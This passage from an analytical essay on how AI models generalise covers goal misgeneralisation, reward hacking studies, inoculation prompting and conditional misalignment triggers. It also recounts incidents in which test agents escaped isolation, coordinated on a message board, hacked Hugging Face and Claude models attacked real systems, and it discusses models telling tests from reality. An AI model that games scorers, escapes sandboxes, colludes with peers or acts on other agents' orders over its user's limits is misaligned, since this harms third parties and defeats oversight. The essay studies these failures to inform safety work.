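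In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported a best score at release of 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, after rescoring. In July the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on its standard harness, which does not depend on which company's model is playing. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a harness with OpenAI's own method of context management, meaning how a system decides what to keep in view from a long record of earlier moves. The foundation uses the 62.7% for comparison with other models.

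This looks like strong evidence of adaptation, because a model can't pass an unseen game by remembering another game's solution, and models from two companies improved enormously within six months. A sceptic can reply that developers knew the format from March on and could have trained their models on thousands of similar games. The unseen games would then be new only in the way that XLand's held-out tasks were new to its agents, as unfamiliar examples from a family the model had practised. Both views may be right. Practice on many games of discovery could teach a model the general skill of exploring, or it could teach the model which features ARC-AGI-3's designers tend to use.

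The 37-point gap between the two harnesses also has more than one possible explanation. Changing the harness gave the model no new knowledge of the games, so its failures on the standard one were not due to a lack of facts in training or a general inability to work out rules. The model may have lost track of what it had already discovered. Or it may have become used to OpenAI's method of context management in training, which would make the standard harness the unfamiliar part. IQuest-Q1's developers varied the harness in training to guard against this kind of dependence.

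Independent designers could help settle this by building a second set of games that require the same kind of discovery in a different form, such as exchanging text with a simulated machine. They would first check that people find the new games as easy as the originals, then test the models before any developer has seen the format. If GPT-6 Astra also scored about 60% on these games, with a harness as plain as the standard one, training aimed at the ARC-AGI-3 format would be unlikely to explain its original score. A fall to 10% would suggest that most of the gain came from practising the ARC-AGI-3 format.

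### Problems that nobody has solved

In mathematics, testers can rule out memorised answers by using unsolved problems. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, many of which can be stated briefly, and other mathematicians have kept a list of those still open. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, has included 68 open Erdős problems in FrontierMath, its collection of difficult mathematics problems.

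Anyone who tests a system on open problems has to check after each success whether the problem had already been solved. In the study by Feng and colleagues, an agent settled 13 problems listed as open, but eight of them already had published solutions, and only five of the agent's solutions seemed new. Finding a forgotten proof is useful to mathematicians, but the system may have done it by searching through familiar text.

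A new proof shows that the system went beyond the answers in its training data, but the system may not have left its native environment altogether. The definitions, the techniques and many failed or partial attempts are in the literature, and the proof may combine them in a new way. The problems that a system solves first may also be those closest to known methods. To judge how far a proof departs from earlier work, mathematicians would have to compare its main steps with published ones, and they may not agree.

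A model's failure on an open problem reveals very little, since mathematicians have failed on it too. The problem may require rare methods, be too difficult, or even be impossible to settle from the usual axioms. Solving one can refute the claim that models only repeat what they have read, but open problems are nearly useless for finding the limits of a model's competence. Researchers learn more about those limits from pairs of tasks that are equally easy for a person, such as decoding shift ciphers of 12 and 13.

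## Whether goals carry over as widely as skills

The tests with ciphers, rare languages and unseen games measured whether a model could do what someone asked of it, not which goals it pursues. Varied training may make abilities general and still leave those goals undetermined, because many goals usually fit the same training record.

A goal here is a result that an agent's behaviour brings about across situations, whether or not the agent wants anything. Suppose a developer trains a payments agent in simulated banks where every invoice is genuine. Paying what the bank owes and emptying the invoice queue then require the same actions, so the training score cannot favour either goal. The agent learns to read invoices in any layout and to obtain any missing approval. When a forged invoice arrives at a real bank, an agent that has learned to empty the queue will use those skills to get the forgery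 paid.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that stay capable in new conditions but earn little reward because they appear to pursue a goal other than the intended one. They consider this more dangerous than a loss of skill, because an agent that loses its skills can only cause accidents, while one that keeps them can use them to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

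### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to avoid obstacles to reach a coin, which is always at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well skills carry over to newly generated levels.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on video game levels where the coin was always at the far right, then put the coin somewhere else. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

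Raw scores can hide this. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50% because a character running to the right often hits the coin by accident.

Langosco and colleagues also made the wall at the end of the level permeable, to see whether the agent was heading for the wall or just going right. It ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so one training run had produced two different substitutes for the coin.

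When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin far more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level coped with coins placed anywhere. Another million arrangements of obstacles from the original generator would not have had this effect, because the coin would still have been at the end of every level.

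Sometimes the reward doesn't determine which goal was intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. A developer who wanted the agent to seek lines would call this a failure, but nothing in training had indicated whether the goal was the colour or the shape.

### Searching for the levels that separate two goals

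Adding levels with a displaced coin works only if someone has thought of displacing the coin. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tried to make training find such levels by itself. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the substitute goal there perfectly and still earn less than it could have. The loss is the agent's regret:

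regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is the level, π is the agent's way of acting, V is its expected reward, and the maximum is over every possible way of acting π′.

In a maze game, a mouse might earn 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese that is in the top left corner in 999 of 1,000 levels. If every level is solvable, a mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.999, and one that looks for the cheese averages 1. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average would accept either. Regret is the gap between the best possible score and the mouse's score, so the mouse that runs to the corner has a regret of 0 in the ordinary levels and 1 in the odd one. If an opponent chose the levels to maximise regret, that mouse would face the odd level repeatedly until it learned to look for the cheese. The minimax regret objective is to keep the highest regret an opponent could cause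 as low as possible.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if ordinary training tolerates a shortfall of ε, and levels that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute make up a share α ≤ ε of training, then some acceptable agent pursues the substitute. They also prove that an agent within ε of the minimax optimum comes within ε of the best possible reward on any mixture of the available levels. The first result shows only that ordinary training can accept an agent with the substitute goal. Which goal a network learns also depends on which is easier for it to learn.

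They then trained agents in three maze games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. With random variation, the standard method, agents learned the wrong goal in two games until the share reached about 10%, and in the third until about 1%. The regret-based methods train more on levels where estimated regret is high. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, they all succeeded at 1%, and some did at lower shares. The best version also made small edits to those levels and used a program that calculated the highest possible score exactly. It learned the right goal in all three games at every share above zero.

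Few real tasks come with such a program, so the practical method estimates the highest possible score on each level from the agent's best result there. In a game called Keys and Chests, agents rarely reached a high score on distinguishing levels by chance, so the estimate was poor and the editing method did worse than plain random variation. The methods also struggled when distinguishing levels were so rare that training almost never included one. Editing could solve that, even starting with no distinguishing levels, but only if the edits could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

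Searching for regret also depends on the reward being correct in the rare levels, which matters a great deal for the bank. If the scorer in the simulated banks gives a point for every processed invoice, paying a forged one causes no regret, so the search will not find the problem.

### Habits learned from a faulty scorer

Developers often score a language model's code with automatic tests, which a model can sometimes pass without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. Unlike the CoinRun failure, this behavior earns a high score in training, so the scoring is at fault. But it raises the same question about what carries over. A model that learns to cheat a test might have learned a trick for that kind of test, a general habit of chasing scores, or a wider disregard for what people want.

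In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), Jose and Stastny tried to reproduce a 2025 Anthropic finding that learning to cheat in training can lead a model to misbehave more widely. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B by reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and told it about tricks such as ending the program before the tests ran. Models that took up the tricks came to use them nearly all the time. The researchers then put the models in unrelated scenarios. In one, a trading assistant could fabricate a compliance violation by a human colleague to get its own programme expanded. In another, a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor it. Misbehaviour rose as models learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs where they never learned to.

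Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute got a less consistent result with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described the tricks. But in the runs they list as showing the worst misbehaviour in this setting, misbehaviour averaged only 4.0% to 6.4% across their tests. For the Olmo models, much of that came from the scenario with the framed colleague, where the rate was 18% to 27%. It reached 65% in that scenario for one small Olmo model that had first trained on documents about the tricks.

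Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found that learning to cheat on coding tasks led to almost no wider misbehaviour. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on many kinds of coding task that needed different tricks. Both models became inventive at cheating. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on new tasks, especially ones similar to those in training. But their scores stayed near zero on six tests of wider misbehaviour, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and only a slight drive to use them.

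They suggest that the variety of their tasks may have kept the habit narrow. A model that always succeeds with one or two tricks might learn to cheat in general, whereas one that needs many tricks might learn each as a separate skill. But they doubt that their tasks were more varied than Anthropic's, where the habit did spread. Another possible explanation is that the reinforcement learning was too short or poorly tuned. Both models did become broadly misaligned (inclined towards harmful aims that their developers did not intend) when the researchers trained them directly on examples of bad behaviour, so they are not immune. In all three studies, models learned to cheat in training, but whether the habit then spreads to other kinds of misbehaviour seems to depend on details that nobody has yet isolated.

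### What it means to keep a habit narrow

One of those details is how developers describe the cheating during training. Jose and Stastny added an instruction saying that cheating the tests was acceptable in this case, a technique called inoculation prompting. The models still cheated, but they misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never learned to cheat. The behaviour and the reward were the same with and without the instruction, so the difference in misbehaviour must come from what the model associated with cheating. Golechha and colleagues also tried such instructions, but they accept in a comment on their post that low rates and wide error bars make those results hard to interpret.

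Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model the same idea beforehand by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. The model came to speak well of cheating and defended it in debate. Yet after reinforcement learning without the instruction, it misbehaved more than models that had never read the documents, with overall scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Another set of documents linked cheating to judging actions by their consequences, and models trained on these did give more answers of that kind after learning to cheat, as intended.

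Their explanation is that pretraining had already linked cheating to wider wrongdoing but had not linked it to any theory of ethics. A few hundred million tokens could create a new link but not override one formed over perhaps trillions. If they are right, pretraining is still part of the native environment of a model's goals and influences what later rewards teach it. But they tested only one model in one environment, and the documents caused some misbehaviour even before the reinforcement learning.

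Inoculation may also tie a habit to a context without removing it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated on nearly every task when the prompt contained a certain sentence, and almost never when researchers removed it. This still helps users who never write the sentence.

In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues show that misaligned behavior can stay mostly hidden until a prompt resembles the harmful training data. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary helpful chat and computer code with undisclosed security holes. On standard questions unrelated to code, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When a prompt asked for the answer to be formatted as code, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. In another experiment, the only harmful examples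 were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. The model gave no harmful answers to a user who said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

The same researchers found that an inoculation prompt could become a trigger, as could prompts of similar form with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the training examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, as in typical reinforcement learning. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they may overstate the problem for models trained with reinforcement learning.

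Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, found that when a user typed the training instruction back in, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned in their main tests of an improved inoculation method. When they replaced the instruction with an invented token that no user can type, the rate fell to at most 8%. Their analysis suggests that the token hides the behaviour in a region that ordinary input cannot reach, rather than deleting it. With access to the model's parameters, they could still construct prompts that recovered much of the behaviour in one of three models and some of it in another. Inoculation is also used beyond small experiments, since Anthropic has used it in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

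A harmful habit can therefore have a native environment even in a model that handles code, recipes and fishing trips equally well. If the habit doesn't appear on standard questions, that is weak evidence that it won't appear on prompts that resemble the training data. The weighting view explains this better than the claim that broad training removes all boundaries.

### The analogy with evolution

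Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, see the same split in human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but it gave people appetites for things like sweet food and sex rather than the aim of leaving as many descendants as possible. Those appetites served reproduction while conditions stayed roughly the same. Human skills carried over to new conditions, and people used them to make artificial sweeteners and contraceptives. Yudkowsky and Soares expect trained systems to diverge from their developers' aims in a similar way.

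The best reason to take the analogy seriously is that natural selection acts on behaviour and its results, so any drive that produces the right behaviour at the time will survive. Langosco and colleagues add that substitutes for a difficult goal are often simpler to learn and bring more frequent rewards. A meal provides feedback within minutes, while a grandchild takes decades. An agent with limited experience may even achieve the original goal better by pursuing the substitute. Gradient training also rewards behaviour and favours whatever is easier to learn.

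Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the inference from human evolution to a "sharp left turn", in which AI systems suddenly become much more general while the methods that kept their goals in line fail. Pope argues that every brain learns from birth, through rewards and prediction errors, so a person who grows up today is a fresh training run on new data, not a system trained on the savanna and then deployed in a city. Evolution adjusted only the genes. He estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the 20 years evolution takes for a single step, and death then erases everything the brain learned except what culture passes on. The brain's learning objective also did not include the number of descendants.

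A developer, by contrast, adjusts the network itself at every step towards a chosen objective. Pope concludes that human drives diverged from reproduction because of an arrangement no sensible developer would copy, and that they therefore provide no evidence about AI.

Pope is right that we cannot infer from the human case how far AI systems will diverge. But CoinRun has none of the features he blames. Langosco and colleagues trained one network directly by gradient steps, stopped training, and put the same network into new levels. This is the sequence that Pope says the human case lacks, and the network still pursued a goal different from the one it was rewarded for.

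Pope could answer that this is evidence from AI, which he wants people to use in place of evolution, and that developers can remedy such a failure once they notice it by changing 2% of the levels. He expects such methods to keep working as systems become more capable. His opponents can reply that someone first had to think of moving the coin, and that an automatic search for the right levels can find only those that its generator can produce and its scorer can judge. They disagree about how well developers can find such situations in time, and experiments on AI systems will do more to settle that than evidence about our ancestors.

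Pope's objection would weaken if developers adopted the continual learning that Sutton and Javed recommend. An agent that kept learning after release would form habits from whatever rewards it received in use, much as a person growing up in a city does.

### Collecting more than a task needs

Acquiring resources is a sensible rule of thumb in many settings, since money, access and computing time help with almost any task. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a version of the game Keys and Chests, in which it earned a reward for each chest it opened and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was close to the best policy. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. It sometimes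 got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory at the edge of the screen.

The agent was as good at finding keys as before, but keys were now plentiful, and it kept collecting them after they had stopped being useful. So a heuristic for acquiring resources can still work in a new environment even when acquiring more no longer serves a purpose, much like the taste for sugar where food is abundant. The heuristic arose under ordinary training conditions, in which the resource was scarce and taking more of it had little downside.

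Language-model agents may well train under similar conditions, if extra permissions or computing time usually help them finish a task and taking them never lowers their score. It is much less certain that they learn to hoard these resources. Yudelson and Ivanov tested whether their models would obtain more processors than the task allowed. The models cheated more as training went on, but mainly by doing long calculations in advance and reusing the results, which looks more like pursuing a higher score than collecting processors.

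A developer could test for hoarding by giving an agent the same task with too little, enough and far too much of some resource available. Suppose a payments agent needs access to three accounts, and the bank's system would let it open ten. If it takes all ten, even though the extra access earns it nothing, rather than just the three it needs, its habit no longer depends on what the task requires. The developer could then add training tasks in which unnecessary access reduces reward, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues' results would suggest. The developer would still have to decide how much access each task needs, and Keys and Chests was the game where the practical regret estimates were least accurate.

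## Which deployment conditions are still new to frontier models

An agent that collects access it doesn't need has brought a habit from training into the bank. Other failures may come from the bank itself, if working there differs from everything the model met in training. Almost any workplace differs in some way, and most of the differences are as harmless to a model as a new brand of letterhead. A deployment condition is new in a way that matters only if it meets three requirements:

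1. The condition had little or no weight in any stage of the model's training.
2. The model cannot look the condition up or infer it from what is in front of it.
3. What the model ought to do there differs from what it ought to do in the conditions it trained on.

An invoice from a company founded last week was not in any model's training data, but the invoice itself contains everything the model needs to handle it. If the central bank redesigns its banknotes, a payments model may have no information about the change, but its payments will be just as correct as before. Neither case is a new condition in this sense. The test also doesn't require harm, as Lloyd and colleagues do for a mismatch, because a model can do well in a new condition by luck.

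The weight requirement covers every stage of training because a model can read a great deal about a situation in pretraining without ever having to act in it. Outsiders can rarely measure the weight and have to rely on what developers publish, so some of the judgments below are estimates.

### Facts that the training data could not contain

A language model learns nothing in training about events after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. If a government raises its sales tax a month after the cutoff, the new rate has no weight in any training stage, and the bank's model should apply it. But a search returns the right rate in a second. The new rate meets two of the requirements and fails the one about looking things up, as do most facts after the cutoff.

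The model still has to run the search. Wang and colleagues stress that generative models often fail silently, giving a fluent wrong answer where older kinds of programs would have stopped. For example, a payment calculated with last year's tax rate looks like any other payment. More training can't supply the new rate, but it can teach a model to check anything that tends to change, such as rates, prices and office-holders. That habit stays useful as the training data age.

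Searching for information doesn't help a model that distrusts what it finds. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 saw the year 2026 on real computer systems and took it as proof that someone had staged them. A plausible explanation is that nearly all its training text was older. Developers could probably weaken this tendency by setting some training tasks in later years, with invented events, just as random textures kept a robot from relying on a table's appearance.

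Private and local knowledge is similar. A model with access to a private contract can read its terms, so only unwritten knowledge, such as a promise made by telephone, meets all three requirements. Further training cannot teach a model about that promise, but it can teach the model to ask someone before making an unusual payment.

Deployment can also differ from training in several ways at once, which Wang and colleagues call a compositional shift. One of their examples is a doctor's question about a new drug for an unfamiliar group of patients, asked in a form that is new to the model. They argue that methods designed for a single kind of shift perform worse under a combination of shifts than their losses under each shift alone would suggest. They base this claim on earlier research and do not measure the effect themselves.

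The bank could measure whether unfamiliar conditions are harder in combination than their separate effects predict. Suppose its model gets 95% of payments right when only the tax rule is new, and the same when only the contract is unusual or only the invoice format is strange. If the three difficulties act independently, the model should get about 86% right when all three occur together (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). If it gets 60%, the combination adds a difficulty of its own, and looking up each missing fact will not be enough to fix it.

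### What happened in July 2026

The other conditions have more to do with how models act than with what they know. Much of the best evidence on them comes from one event, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent must use a given weakness in a program to obtain a secret text, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and then gained access to other companies' systems.

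OpenAI let outside investigators read the agents' messages and written reasoning. The investigators came from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of them were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not mean to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which has been released.

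Many of the tasks had no solution. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without solving anything, but they had also read the paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. They then spent much of their effort finding out how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The classifiers found that 97 of the 100 were interested in the scorer's code or workings, and that this was the main motive for about 60. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

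OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents could have handed in the flags they already had and received full marks, so breaking into Hugging Face gained them nothing.

### Tasks longer than the training episodes

METR also estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because few of its current tasks are that long.

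A success rate measured on only a few long tasks is very imprecise. If a model completes four out of eight tasks, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 84% (95% confidence interval), so the result doesn't show whether the model has reached its limit or is far below it. METR's figures show that models have become much better at long tasks, but for this reason they can't show how well models handle tasks that take a person weeks.

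A time horizon measures how much work a task contains, not how long an agent runs. A payments agent may spend a month on invoices that each take a clerk two minutes. Over the month, it builds up a record of earlier decisions, including its mistakes.

Developers rarely publish how long their training episodes are, so it is uncertain how new long tasks are to frontier models. In *No Second Run*, the pretraining records of agents at work average about 91,000 tokens. The transcripts that METR read from the July incident often ran to many millions of tokens, and some agents had enough budget to work for days. These figures come from different companies and models, so they give only a rough idea of the gap. OpenAI is now building training environments that teach models to keep to their original task and permissions over long periods, which suggests that its earlier environments did not do this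 well enough.

Length can also change what an agent ought to do. Suppose 98% of the tasks in training have a solution, and that an agent working on a solvable task has an even chance of cracking it in each hour. If it has failed for two hours, the odds that a solution exists are

0.98 × (1/2)² to 0.02

or about 92%, so it should carry on. After ten hours of failure they are

0.98 × (1/2)¹⁰ to 0.02

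which is less than 5%, so it should stop and tell someone that the task may be impossible. An agent that trains only in two-hour episodes never meets the second situation. Persistence always pays in its training, and it has no reason to learn when to give up.

ExploitGym was much harsher than this. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. If the figure is 35%, the chance that a solution exists falls to about 32% after two hours without success. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and those that reasoned the most drove most of the incident.

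Training could probably close much of this gap. OpenAI is expanding its use of scoring methods that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. The agents in the example could learn this from short episodes with more impossible tasks, rather than from ten-hour ones. But some problems may appear only after days of work, such as a small misreading on Monday that has affected every decision by Friday. Training on these problems takes a lot of computing, because a hundred-hour episode uses about as much as a hundred one-hour episodes and ends in a single score.

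### Large groups of agents

Pretraining data includes a great deal of writing about how crowds, committees and conspiracies go wrong, but models are less familiar with acting in a group themselves. OpenAI lets agents delegate work to one another in some training samples, but nothing in its account suggests that it trained them in groups of a thousand.

A rule that suits a small team assigned by the developer can fail in such a group. In the small team, a message from another agent is usually a legitimate part of the work, so acting on it is sensible. On the message board, anyone could issue instructions despite having no authority to do so. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because the user had not asked for it. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued.

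The agent could have worked out that a fellow agent had no power to grant that permission, so this case only partly meets the requirement that a model cannot infer the condition. But the agents could not see the whole group or what its combined work would lead to. METR traced many assignments to a single agent that organised large projects to deceive the scorer. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that originated with it, often through other agents. An agent at the end of such a chain may see a small technical request without knowing its purpose.

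The number of agents involved also seems to have made the attack look acceptable. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. One of them noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner through a hacked system and ask for access, because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none did so.

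Copies of one model also differ from a group of people because they share the same weaknesses. Suppose ten human reviewers each catch 90% of forged invoices. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss only one forgery in ten billion. Ten copies of a model that each catch 90% but overlook the same forgeries will together miss one in ten, as a single copy would. A bank that adds copies as a safeguard could therefore get little more protection than one copy provides. Human reviewers share blind spots too, but rarely to this degree.

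OpenAI is building training environments that teach models to distrust instructions from agents that lack the authority to give them. This should help with cases like the six-minute deadline, which a developer can reproduce with two agents. Behaviour that appears only when hundreds of agents interact is harder to train on, because producing each example requires running the whole group. Developers could run such groups in sealed environments, though they learned in July how hard these are to seal.

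### Abilities that no person has had

If nobody has ever been able to do something, no text records people doing it well or badly. A model that gains the ability has no examples to learn from and can't find any by searching the web.

Scale alone seldom produces this situation. In another incident Anthropic described, a model that could not reach its assigned target scanned about 9,000 others. No person could do that by hand, but security specialists have used programs to do it for decades, and laws and professional rules govern when it is allowed.

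Some conditions the agents faced in the July incident had no close human parallel. Some agents had exact duplicates with the same task. The agent that founded the message board handed its notes to a duplicate with a far larger budget, and the duplicate then organised much of the cheating. An agent's container, the closed-off computer environment in which it works, could also reset, which returned the agent to an earlier state of its memory but left its messages on the board.

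Human writing offers comparisons for these abilities, such as a colleague's handover or a patient with amnesia, but the comparisons can mislead. Several agents risked their own runs, or ended them early, to find out something for the others. They called this a sacrifice, and one that wanted to back out reasoned that "fairness" required it to go ahead. The agents were applying a human ideal to a situation where it lacked its usual meaning. In human stories, giving up one's life for others is among the best things a person can do. An agent that ends a run with little budget left loses almost nothing by comparison, and the sacrifice gave the agents a better way to cheat.

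A bank's model could read the accounts of every business customer overnight and estimate which of them will fail within a year. When a careful loan officer suspects that one firm is in trouble and stops lending to it, the rest of the local economy barely notices. If the model stops lending to 3,000 firms on the same morning, some will fail because their suppliers have lost their credit. This situation is only partly new, since economists have written at length about credit crunches, but no loan officer has had to decide what to do when their own caution could cause one.

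Abilities of this kind meet the requirements about weight and about looking things up better than any other condition. People often don't know whether the right behaviour differs, which limits what training can do. Developers can reward only what somebody recognises as good, so people have to work out how a model should use an ability before training it to do so. There is little evidence of how a model would use such an ability in honest work, because the incident reports concern agents that were cheating.

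### Consequences in place of a score

In most reinforcement learning, each attempt ends with a score and the training environment resets, undoing any damage the model did. When a model is deployed in a bank, money it transfers may not be recoverable, and often nobody scores its work.

This changes how much an agent should risk on a guess. Suppose a payments model has an 80% chance of getting a difficult payment right. If training allows three tries and reports each error, the model will succeed 99.2% of the time just by trying (1 − 0.2³). At the bank, the first wrong payment is a loss, so the same model fails one time in five. Phoning the supplier first would have wasted time in training, but it is the right thing to do at the bank. The holes in XLand had the same effect, since they all had exits until a hand-made test included one without an exit.

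Live consequences have little weight in the stage where models learn to act, although pretraining text is full of them. The bank can also tell the model that its payments are real. Live consequences therefore meet the requirement about weight only in the stage where models learn to act, and they fail the requirement about finding out unless something misleads the model.

METR found strong evidence that agents in the July incident knew they were doing something unintended, which makes it unlikely that they mistook the real world for an exercise. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face's systems. The instructions also clearly limited agents to the intended weakness. Cheating was wrong in training too, so the right behaviour had not changed, as it must for a condition to count as new. A habit from training explains the incident better than a new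 condition does.

OpenAI found evidence of such a habit when it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the internal model. Agents had increasingly looked for hidden files or scoring code and probed the limits of their tools, and training had then reinforced this behaviour. Serious cases of unauthorised communication also became more common during such a run. OpenAI believes these began as a side effect of training agents to work together. Before these models, METR (2025) had already reported AI systems that cheated on its tests although they were aware that users did not want this.

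The link between training and the incident still rests on OpenAI's own analysis, and the company says only that the reinforced behaviour "may have contributed". The investigators from METR and Redwood Research had no mandate to examine how the behaviour arose in training. Before their investigation began, METR had urged companies to find out how training and deployment conditions produce the motives behind such incidents, The Decoder reported.

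OpenAI also reports a result that suggests the agents may not carry this habit everywhere. After the incident, it built a test that measures how often a model tries to break into the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. The instructions may rule out such behaviour, or the habit may be tied to surroundings like those in training, as the misaligned answers of Dubiński and colleagues were tied to prompts that resembled the harmful data. In either case, a bank that connects to the model through its own software cannot count on the same reduction and should measure the rate in its own set-up.

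The incidents at Anthropic are a better example of a new condition. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, belonging to three outside organisations in total. The prompts said that the environment was a simulation without internet access. The internet was available because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests, so the models found real companies when they searched for their targets.

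Here the right behaviour does differ, because attacking a staged company is the assignment and attacking a real one is a crime. Training had presumably given almost no weight to real companies inside a supposed simulation. Whether the models could have found out is less clear, since the prompt had told them something false, and the three models responded in different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, and continued each time. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
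- Claude Mythos 5 put harmful code on a real public software site, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on it had written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
- A newer research model treated real systems as staged for most of its run, broke into one, and stopped when it found evidence that the system was real.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' aims. That fairly describes how they began, since a human tester with the same false briefing might also have attacked the first company. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had the correct information and carried on. A habit of finishing the task explains those four runs better than ignorance of the condition does. Anthropic also thinks that a human tester who went to the lengths Mythos 5 did would probably have realized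 this was no longer an exercise.

Training can close part of this gap. A developer can simulate losses, penalise irreversible actions and reward a model for checking before it acts. But simulated losses have no real consequences, and a model that learns to recognise simulations can learn to be careful only in them, or only outside them.

### Recognising a test

Mythos 5 decided that it was in a simulation partly because it did not recognise the genuine certificates that secured its connections. Even a model that weighs the evidence perfectly can be wrong about whether it is in a simulation if its initial assumptions reflect the mix of situations in its training.

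Suppose 99 out of every 100 realistic computer systems that a model met in training were staged. It now notices a detail that every real system has, but only one in ten staged systems. The odds that this system is staged are

99 × 0.1 to 1 × 1

or 9.9 to 1, so the model should be 91% sure that nothing is at stake. At a bank, where 99 out of 100 systems are real, the odds after noticing the same detail are

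1 × 0.1 to 99 × 1

or about one in a thousand. The model reads the detail correctly in both places. Only the weights of the two situations have changed, which is how the view of a native environment as a weighting says a mismatch can arise among familiar things.

Developers often try to make their tests more realistic, so that models behave in them as they would in use. Anthropic points out that security exercises commonly include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence of a real one. A model trained on similarly realistic tests learns that convincing surroundings are often fake, which may make it careless when they are real.

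Recognising tests also affects what developers can learn from them. Let p be the rate at which a model takes harmful actions when it treats a situation as a test, and q the rate when it treats it as real. If it treats a share r of the test runs as tests, and a share s of its real jobs as tests, then

rate in testing = r × p + (1 − r) × q

rate in use = s × p + (1 − s) × q

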